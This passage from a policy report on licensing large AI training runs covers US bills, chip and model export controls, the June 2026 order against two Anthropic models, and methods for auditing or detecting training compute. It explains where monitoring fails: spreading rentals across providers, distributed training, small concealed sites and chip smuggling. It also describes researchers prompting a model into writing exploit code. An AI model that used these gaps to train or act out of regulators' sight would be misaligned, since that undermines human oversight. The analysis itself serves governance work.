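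A third bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train at US cloud prices and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A newly released model would have no earnings from the previous year, so the department's power might not apply to it when officials knew least about it. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not cover the Hugging Face breach, which began in such a test. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that breach.

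None of these proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November. Trahan published an outline of a new version on 19 November, without waiting for the original to advance. The new version would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one, whereas the original would have overridden them. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that the full text was still unpublished, so it was too early to tell whether the suspension power would change.

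Trahan may have to proceed without her Republican co-author, Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that he had not agreed to the changes, which include audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Anthropic's text had less formal status because it was a draft that the company was circulating among lawmakers. On 20 October Stanciuc reported that Anthropic would rewrite the part that overrides state laws because the wording was "not precise enough". The reported revision did not cover the court-order requirement.

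Any bill not passed before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers but will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in rules for frontier models but describes their scope and timing as uncertain.

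## Export licences for chips and models

Since 2022 the United States has required licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China and some other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides who gets one. In June 2026 the department used the same body of law to restrict two finished models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The United States does not license training runs, and these export controls are the closest working examples of licensing access to compute, although they aim to keep technology from the wrong foreign users rather than to make training safer.

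### How a chip licence works

BIS lists the goods, software and technology it controls in *The Commerce Control List* (eCFR). Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and the most advanced AI chips come under 3A090.

US export rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 scores about 15,800. It runs faster with 8-bit numbers, but this does not change its legal status because the shorter bit length cancels the gain in speed. In October 2023, BIS set the main limit at 4,800, just below the older A100's score of 4,992.

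Whether a chip above the limit needs a licence depends on where it is going and who will own it. Until November 2026, the requirement covered about 40 countries. It also covered buyers anywhere whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, were in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Nvidia therefore needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Paris, but not to supply a French company there.

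The exporter applies for the licence and must state the total TPP of the order. BIS will generally approve no more chips than the purchase order specifies, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. The State, Defense and Energy departments also review applications. Depending on the destination, officials presume approval, presume denial or decide case by case, and they can attach conditions. An order for 10,000 H100s has a total TPP of about 158 million. Officials can use that figure to work out how much computing power the buyer will gain, but not what the buyer will train.

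### What Chinese companies can buy or rent

Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would deny licences to export advanced chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for some chips, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, but not Nvidia's faster B200.

Under the conditions in the Federal Register, the exporter must show that US customers will still have enough supply, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received for domestic use. The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent prohibited parties from getting remote access. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* adds that an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and that H200s imported into the United States on their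 way to China incur a 25 per cent tariff.

None of these conditions limits the size of a training run. Financial Express reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by November 2026, and that around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia had by then stopped shipping H200s to China, without publicly explaining why. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H200s would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under ten months, and 600,000 would take about five days.

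Case-by-case review also gives officials a lot of discretion. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. If that is right, shifting political priorities can loosen a licensing system without any change to its rules.

A company that cannot buy chips may still be able to rent them. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The industry therefore thought that data centres in countries such as Malaysia could serve Chinese customers. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies from China, Macau or the other embargoed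 countries access to more than 12 million TPP. It also requires licences to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers are exempt if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States and the exporter meets reporting requirements.

The limit of 12 million TPP is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, these chips would take four months to repeat DeepSeek-V3's training and just over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. The limit applies to one data centre or to several linked ones, so a developer might stay below it by renting from unconnected providers.

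The rule relies on suppliers to check their customers' customers. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that if a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the rule presumes the supplier knows a licence is needed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that a data centre must also get permission if it later begins renting that much capacity to a Chinese company, even for chips it already has. The rule comes closer to licensing the use of compute than an ordinary chip licence does, but it still depends on who the customer is.

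BIS now maintains that renting computing to Chinese companies has been illegal since October 2023, because a rule issued that month banned exports "for an entity" based in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) objects that the rule did not expressly mention rented computing. A provider that relied on the usual reading, that renting was allowed, could have been breaking the law for three years without knowing it. A domestic licence would have the same problem if it were unclear whether the duty fell on the developer of a training run or the owner of the chips.

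### The AI Diffusion Framework

In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued much broader export rules called the AI Diffusion Framework. They would have required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with exceptions for close allies, small orders and approved data-centre operators. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the framework's aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries that accepted security conditions.

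Most countries were neither close allies nor embargoed, and each of these could have received chips totalling up to 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A single developer using all of them could have completed a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months, but a country's universities, cloud companies and government would normally have competed for the same chips.

The framework also created ECCN 4E091, an entry for model weights (a model's trained parameters). A developer would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, for example to copy them to a foreign data centre. Open-weight models were exempt, since anyone could already download them. Developers would have had to calculate their training compute to know whether they needed a licence, but the rule would not have restricted training in the United States.

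Companies were due to start complying with most of the framework on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would rescind the framework, which it said had "stifled American innovation" and would damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

Legally, BIS's May announcement only stopped enforcement of the rule, although Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the announcement as the rescission. The August 2026 CustomsMobile copy of the regulations still has instructions for applicants whose destination is subject to a country allocation. A November 2026 rule formally repealed the earlier rule and also removed ECCN 4E091, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

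| Control | In June 2026 | After 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for advanced chips to China and other listed destinations | Enforced | Enforced, with five more countries |
| Chip allocations by country | On the books but not enforced | Repealed |
| ECCN 4E091, weights of closed models above 10^26 operations | On the books but not enforced | Repealed |
| Licences for renting computing to Chinese companies | Not explicit, though BIS says the 2023 rule covered it | Explicit above 12 million TPP |
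| Letters imposing a licence requirement on one company | Available | Available |

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work.

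Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, based on a copy of the letter, reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

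Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening, including Americans, whose use the order did not prohibit. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. It adds that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts.

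The evidence came from Amazon researchers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found in tests that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

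On 26 June, Lutnick allowed named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. In his letter, he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. Anthropic then trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and computing for its tests. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

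Lutnick said in a statement quoted by GovConWire that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". This wording resembles that of a product licence, although no statute required Fable 5 to have one. Anthropic also said it was still coordinating with the government over which further partners could use Mythos 5, so the government kept some influence over access after the legal requirement ended.

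### The legal basis

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an article on Mondaq by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two provisions that the letter cited as the basis for the order. Harvard Law Review gives the same two. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Some commentary mistakenly names ECCN 4E091 as the basis. It would have been a poor fit, because BIS was not enforcing it and it covered weights, which Anthropic's customers never receive.

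Both provisions were a weak legal basis for the order. Fable 5's customers send prompts and receive answers, and BIS had previously said that remote use of software was not an export. Harvard Law Review suggests the government might argue that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by distillation, but notes that the regulations do not treat the possibility of extracting technology as a release of it. The military-intelligence provision also applies only to particular countries, whereas the order covered every foreign person, including British and Canadian users.

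BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access. That support makes it harder to argue that BIS already had the power, either in June or when it wrote the November rule on rented chips.

### Capability prompted the order, not compute

Nothing in the public record suggests that Fable 5's training compute played a part in the order. The order named two models instead of setting a threshold, and Anthropic has not published the compute used for either. Kessler later told Congress that the order rested on an "evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). He said Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation carries out such assessments.

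The full reason is still uncertain. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised the matter with it. Both explanations concern what the model could do and who could use it.

Anthropic had an interest in showing that weaker models could do the same things. But if its tests were sound, the government restricted one model for an ability that rival models also had. A compute threshold would not have solved this, since a small model like Haiku 4.5 could produce the exploit too. Officials would have needed to run the same test on several models before acting. In a letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), four members of the House ask whether officials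 had done so.

### What the episode suggests about a licensing authority

Commerce acted within three days of the models' release, and Anthropic complied within hours. Such speed is an advantage in an emergency, and it was possible because Anthropic ran the models on servers that it or its cloud partners controlled. Restoring general access took 19 days. That would have been a short time to fix a serious danger, but if Anthropic was right that there was none, customers went a long time without a product they had built into their work.

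Anthropic had little formal notice, though it may have had an informal warning. Axios reports that the administration claims the company had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns. The House members asked when officials first contacted Anthropic and whether they had given it a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what would persuade Commerce to lift the order, which a company needs to know to prepare a good licence application.

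The normal checks on official decisions were weak. Kessler said such a letter did not need the review by other departments that licence applications get. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts most such decisions from the usual procedures for challenging a federal agency in court. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. Anthropic negotiated instead, which was probably quicker but meant making promises about future models to get a current one back on sale.

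Testing before release did not prevent the dispute. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch. A licensing authority could approve a model after similar tests and still face a new finding three days later. A licensing law therefore needs clear rules for suspending licences as well as granting them.

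Some problems remained after Fable 5 returned. Anthropic admitted that the new filter blocked more harmless coding requests, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* records complaints that the model had become worse. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to find out which of their foreign staff could access restricted models, including through internal tools that call a model automatically.

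The order also put pressure on developers to join the government's voluntary testing scheme. When a congressman asked how officials could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution. The threat may well work, but companies would be obeying an unwritten standard, and a smaller developer without Anthropic's access to officials might find it harder to negotiate.

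### Why export control is an imperfect test of a training licence

Export officials mostly have an easier job than a training authority would. They need to know where a chip is going, who will own it and whether that owner is likely to pass it on. A training authority would have to predict what a model will be able to do before it exists, and decide whether its developer's precautions are good enough. BIS's ability to process chip licences is therefore good evidence that an authority can handle applications, attach conditions and make suppliers keep records, but little evidence that officials could judge a safety case.

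The two systems can also conflict. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who mocked the government for wanting to sell advanced chips to China while banning Britain from using America's best models. Each policy is defensible on its own, because chip sales might keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers, and a model might help a foreign attacker immediately. But if the aim is to control who can train dangerous models, restricting chips matters more than restricting access to existing models.

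The June order is even weaker evidence about routine licensing. It applied to one company, used a legal theory that nobody had used before, and came after the model was finished. It did not restrict training. On 13 June, Anthropic could have started a training run ten times the size of the one that produced Fable 5, using American chips and foreign staff, without asking BIS for permission.

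## Checking reported compute and finding unreported training

A training licence would be of little use if developers could misstate their compute or train models without applying. The authority would therefore have to check declared figures and find undeclared training runs. With access to a developer's records, it could already do much of the checking, but to find undeclared runs it would first have to identify the developers responsible.

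Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU's AI Act, President Biden's revoked executive order and the UK's voluntary testing scheme all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. None created an independent technical way to confirm those figures or to find a training run that a developer left out. The European Commission can now demand documents, which developers also write themselves.

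### Auditing a declared figure

Suppose a developer reports a training run of 10^26 FLOP, completed in 90 days on H100 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, each chip completes about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in that time, so the run needs about 32,500 chips. If the developer's inventory lists only 10,000, those chips would have had to run at 130 per cent of their top speed for 16-bit numbers, which is impossible. With 8-bit numbers, they would have had to run at 65 per cent of their top speed, well above what large runs usually achieve.

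The auditor can then estimate the electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about one kilowatt per H100, which gives 33 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database has a more detailed calculation:

IT power = chips × server power per chip × 1.14

site power = IT power × 1.2 to 1.4

The 1.14 multiplier covers other computing equipment, and the second covers cooling and other overheads. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. The 32,500 chips need about 47 megawatts of IT power, and the whole site needs 57 to 66 megawatts of capacity. Epoch AI says average consumption is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, so the site would draw an average of 34 to 53 megawatts and use 73 to 114 gigawatt-hours over the 90 days. A cluster that trained without a break would probably be near the top of that range.

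Cloud bills are better evidence, because a second company holds a copy. This run should appear on the bill as about 70 million chip-hours. A bill for 25 million chip-hours would mean the developer had overstated its compute or done part of the training elsewhere.

These records can expose only large errors. If the developer had declared 8 × 10^25 FLOP instead, the same chips, bills and electricity would imply 32 per cent utilisation, which is normal. An authority with a threshold at 10^26 FLOP could not tell from the hardware records which figure was true.

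Training logs can settle such a case. They record the model's parameter count and how many tokens it had processed at each point, so an auditor can calculate the number of operations. To check that the logs are genuine, the auditor could use proof-of-learning. The developer regularly saves a copy of the partly trained model and records which data came next. The auditor restarts training from one saved copy and checks whether the result matches the next, allowing for small differences because large clusters rarely repeat a calculation exactly.

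If the developer divided the run into 1,000 equal intervals and falsified 5 per cent of them, an auditor who reran ten at random would have a 40 per cent chance of including a false one. This would cost about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. Rerunning 59 intervals would raise the chance to 95 per cent and the cost to about $8 million. That is small compared with the $140 million cost of the run, but the auditor would also need the developer's data, model and a suitable cluster. Ansari judges that the method still needs research. An extension in which chips save the evidence automatically and inspectors examine a sample is no more developed.

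Even a perfect rerun shows only that the declared training happened as described, not whether the developer did other training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used computing equivalent to 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) used the equivalent of 615,000. The cluster of 32,500 would be less than 2 per cent of OpenAI's total and about 5 per cent of SpaceXAI's. The 90 per cent interval around the OpenAI estimate is wide enough to contain 28 such clusters.

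An auditor of a company that large would have to account for all its chips, including those that serve customers and run experiments. Random sampling would make this manageable. If 1 per cent of the chips were doing undeclared work, examining 300 at random would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The authority would need the right to inspect any chip at short notice and a way to tell what it was doing.

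### What could reveal an undeclared run

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an international agreement into three problems: keeping monitored facilities within the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody is monitoring. They group the measures from eight proposals by problem, then ask how small a facility could become before the measures for each problem failed. They conclude that the measures for finding unmonitored chips would fail first.

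Ansari reviewed research published from 2022 to 2026 and rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working systems or prototypes. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means that a mechanism is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means that there is no clear way to build it. Ansari based the ratings on published evidence, not new hardware tests.

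| Evidence | What it can detect | What it misses | What exists in 2026 | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and trade records | Large purchases, suspicious trade routes | Smuggled chips, and what any chip is used for | Outside estimates, but no complete registry | Trade analysis deployable; registry near-term |
| Cloud customer checks | Customers renting enough chips for a large run | Privately owned clusters; rentals spread among providers | Billing records, and checks for some export rules | Billing records deployable; customer checks near-term |
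| Electricity records | Large, steady loads | Whether the load is AI training | Ordinary utility meters | Deployable for rough detection |
| Satellite images and permits | Large data centres and their approximate capacity | Small or concealed sites; who uses a site | Public databases with partial coverage | No separate rating |
| Reports from the chips | A chip's location or number of operations | Chips without the feature | Counters and some security features, but no secure meter | Software location checks near-term; metering requires R&D |

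### Chip sales and the Malaysian gap

Chip sales are the natural starting point because a few companies make and buy most advanced chips. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. An authority could find out where most of that capacity is by asking these five companies. It would also have to ask them who rents their chips, since OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.

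No public body keeps a full count of AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* database relies on company accounts, media reports and analysts' estimates. Its figures are most reliable for Nvidia, which has disclosed some of its shipments, and least reliable for Amazon. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the company that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.1 million to China without naming owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. If those were all H100s, they would supply about 30 of the 90-day clusters, though they are unlikely to be in one place.

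Trade statistics show how chips can go missing from official records. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Countries can classify or value the same shipment differently, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling, but one this large is hard to attribute to bookkeeping alone. At an illustrative $40,000 per H100, $3.2 billion would buy 80,000 chips, enough for two simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

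Officials already knew that Malaysia was a weak point. In March 2025, Fortune reported that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips and that the Malaysian government planned tighter rules.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China by all routes through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity but a third of China's. The estimate covers chips physically taken into China, not foreign chips that Chinese companies rented.

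The estimate of chips smuggled into China combines two calculations. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. It lowers that figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then adds an allowance for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each handles. The two calculations give reasonably close medians of 530,000 and 700,000, respectively.

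Neither calculation has firm inputs. The assumed detection rate has a median of 25 per cent, chosen partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Before the discounts, 300,000 alleged chips would imply a total of 375,000 if investigators had detected 80 per cent of the smuggling, and 3 million if they had detected 10 per cent. Two cases also account for about nine-tenths of the alleged chips. One involves employees of the server maker Supermicro, and the other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that buys Nvidia chips for data centres in Malaysia.

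The Megaspeed case shows the value of counting chips on site, because import records alone would not have revealed a problem. Bloomberg, cited by Epoch AI, reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's data centres. The missing 50,000 might have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

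C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, used documents for individual shipments to identify 50 that carried restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, less than 0.5% of the gap in the Malaysian statistics. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

Some national totals use the same kind of records. Customs and production data put 72 per cent of AI computing capacity since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The Chinese share would be too low if many smuggled chips were missing from the records. Federal Reserve (2026) staff treat data on Chinese clusters as lower limits, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* says the question is unanswered.

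Sales records therefore work well for identifying companies that could do frontier training openly, but much less well for finding a buyer who is willing to break the law. The records miss more chips than a cluster for a 10^26 FLOP training run would need.

### Checking cloud customers

A cloud company knows how many chips each customer rents and for how long, because it bills for them. It could add up a customer's chip-hours and alert the authority when the total reached, say, half the chip-hours a licensed run would need. It could do this without seeing the customer's code or data.

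Chip-hours alone are not enough to tell training from other work. Software can help by examining patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari cites a classifier that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. Even at that accuracy, there would be many false alarms where training is rare. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were training and the classifier was right 95 per cent of the time for both training and other jobs, it would flag 95 training jobs and 495 others. Nobody has systematically tested how the classifier performs when a customer tries to mislead it.

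Customer checks also miss companies that own their chips, and no single provider sees what a customer rents elsewhere. An authority could identify some customers who rent from several providers by collecting reports from all providers in its country and matching accounts by their real owners, but it would need other governments' help with providers abroad. The US rule of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies requires suppliers to check who is renting, including their customers' customers, but not whether the renters are training a model.

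Training spread over many sites would weaken customer checks and most other methods in the table. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are still far from the frontier. Training one of that size on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the American threshold. Researchers do not know whether distributed training can keep up with single-site training. If it can, sharing records among providers and countries will matter more than monitoring large sites.

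### Looking for data centres

Frontier training uses so much power that its data centers are hard to disguise. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations in satellite images, then checks building and air-quality permits. It counts and measures the fans on the cooling units to estimate how much heat they can remove, and from that how much power the chips can use. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, this method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts for seven cooling towers, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

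The method is less precise elsewhere. Epoch AI thinks 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimated the 90-day cluster at 47 megawatts of IT power, the true figure could easily be 34 or 66 megawatts. With H100s at the same utilisation, a cluster in that range could complete between 7 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. At one Microsoft site, Epoch AI initially mistook one kind of cooling for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for the building.

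Epoch AI's database covered about 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the sites are in the United States, but satellite images can also reveal sites in countries whose governments publish little. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest site in the world, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI warns that the database may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. The 90-day cluster, at 57 to 66 megawatts, is below that threshold.

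An authority that searched more thoroughly could probably find a site of that size if nobody was hiding it. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at around 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. They base this on a single study, in which software recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. The smaller a site is, the more it looks like an ordinary commercial building. They cannot rule out that a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s would escape notice, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

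Ten thousand H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would take just under ten months to complete 10^26 FLOP. Satellites are therefore fairly well suited to finding training runs at the American threshold, if developers are in a hurry and do not conceal their sites. They are poorly suited to enforcing lower thresholds, because a thousand chips could reach 10^25 FLOP in the same time. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, about a six-hundredth of the smallest size that satellites can reliably find.

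Utilities already meter every large customer's electricity use, but a steady load of 10 megawatts could come from a cryptocurrency mine, a paper mill or a chemical plant rather than an AI data centre. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would misclassify other computing as AI training. Once inspectors know about a data centre, they still have to find out who uses it and for what, which Epoch AI often cannot tell from outside.

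### Chips that report on themselves

The most direct solution would be a chip that counted its own operations and reported the total securely. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, data transfers and power, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's built-in software. They might be good enough for a cooperative company under domestic law, but they would be poor evidence against one that wanted to cheat.

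Researchers have proposed stronger designs. One scatters thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each with a computing allowance that runs down until an authority renews it. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's area. Ansari doubts that circuits so small leave enough room for protection against physical attack. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure, where it monitors everything entering and leaving the AI chip and erases its secret keys if someone breaks the seal. This design is easier to protect, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.

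Existing security features in chips cannot yet verify frontier training runs. An outsider can confirm which software an H100 is running, but the system for this does not work across several chips, and frontier runs use thousands.

Location checks are closer to use. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. Because no signal travels faster than light, an answer within ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. An answer that fast to a server in Kuala Lumpur would show that a chip sold to Malaysia was not in Beijing, more than 4,000 kilometres away. A network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years, according to research that Ansari cites. Such checks could have flagged diverted chips much sooner, but they would not show what a chip was computing.

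Ansari quotes an estimate that a secure meter would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work started at the end of 2026, meters would become widespread between 2032 and 2034. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would take about 2.4 × 10^23 by the middle of 2032. Twenty-four H100s could do that training in ten months, and millions of older chips without meters already exist. Meters would still help with frontier training, which will need the newest chips, but they would come too late to control the capabilities of 2026's models.

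The chip industry may also become harder to control while this work goes on. Governments can demand new features now because TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all advanced AI chips. Ansari warns that this leverage will shrink as other countries, especially China, build their own chip industries. Importing countries may refuse chips that a foreign government could switch off.

### Which licences an authority could enforce

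Governments can already enforce licences to buy chips at the point of sale, as the export system shows. These licences work best when the buyer is a large company with assets and a reputation in the licensing country. Smuggling limits what they can do abroad. A chip registry with regular on-site counts would catch cases like Megaspeed's earlier, and it would need more inspectors and legal powers but no new technology.

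An authority could also license large clusters and cloud rentals within its territory. Sites above 10 megawatts would be hard to hide, and cloud companies already have the necessary billing records. Licensing clusters of 100 H100s, as Miotti and colleagues propose, would depend much more on owners declaring them.

A licensing authority can enforce a training licence against known developers through audits, penalties for false statements and protection for employees who report violations, but it would learn about most breaches afterwards. It would need secure meters to stop a run automatically at its permitted total. Without them, it could put inspectors in the data centre or require the cloud company to cut off the chips after an agreed number of hours. A cutoff would cap the run fairly well on rented machines, but not on a developer's own.

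The release of a commercial model is the easiest step to police, because a company cannot sell a model to the public in secret. But secret use inside a company is as hard to detect as secret training.

International limits need the strongest verification, because each government would have to trust findings about the other's most valuable technology. Koopmanschap and Barten believe monitors could, if necessary, enforce the rules at declared facilities with existing methods, by staying on site and cutting the power when in doubt. Ansari stresses that the tools most useful for a treaty are the least developed. Both can be right, because inspectors who can cut the power do not need advanced chips. But Koopmanschap and Barten leave politics out of their analysis, and a government would have to accept foreign inspectors inside its leading laboratories. Advanced chips could make inspections less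 intrusive and so make agreement more likely, but neither the chips nor the inspectors would reveal a cluster that a government had successfully hidden.

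## The arguments for and against compute licensing

A licence for large training runs might not be worth having even if an authority could enforce it. In late 2026, few people were asking for one. Most supporters of requiring official permission wanted it for AI companies or finished models, and most of their opponents accepted some lighter regulation.

### The case for asking permission first

*Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, argues for licensing on the grounds that no payment could make up for a catastrophe on the scale that AI developers warn about. It points out that insurance, bonds and compensation funds can pay the victims when a chemical plant explodes, but these all assume that money can make up for the damage. The article concludes that only rules that apply beforehand will work, and it also asks for independent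 testing and legal authority to halt dangerous work.

The article also argues that developers are unlikely to stop voluntarily, because they have signed huge computing contracts that they mostly cannot cancel. There is some evidence to the contrary. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed pre-training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment, and says it will wait longer if the improvements are inadequate. But Anthropic alone decides when to end the delay, and its rivals need not wait.

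A licence also puts the burden of proof on the developer. Belfield argues that a run should not go ahead unless regulators can be assured that its risks are low. If the evidence is inconclusive, a developer who needs a licence has to wait, whereas under a power to stop dangerous models it could carry on because the government would have to show the danger. Supporters prefer licensing because wrongly delaying a model costs money and forgoes some benefits, while wrongly permitting one could do irreversible harm.

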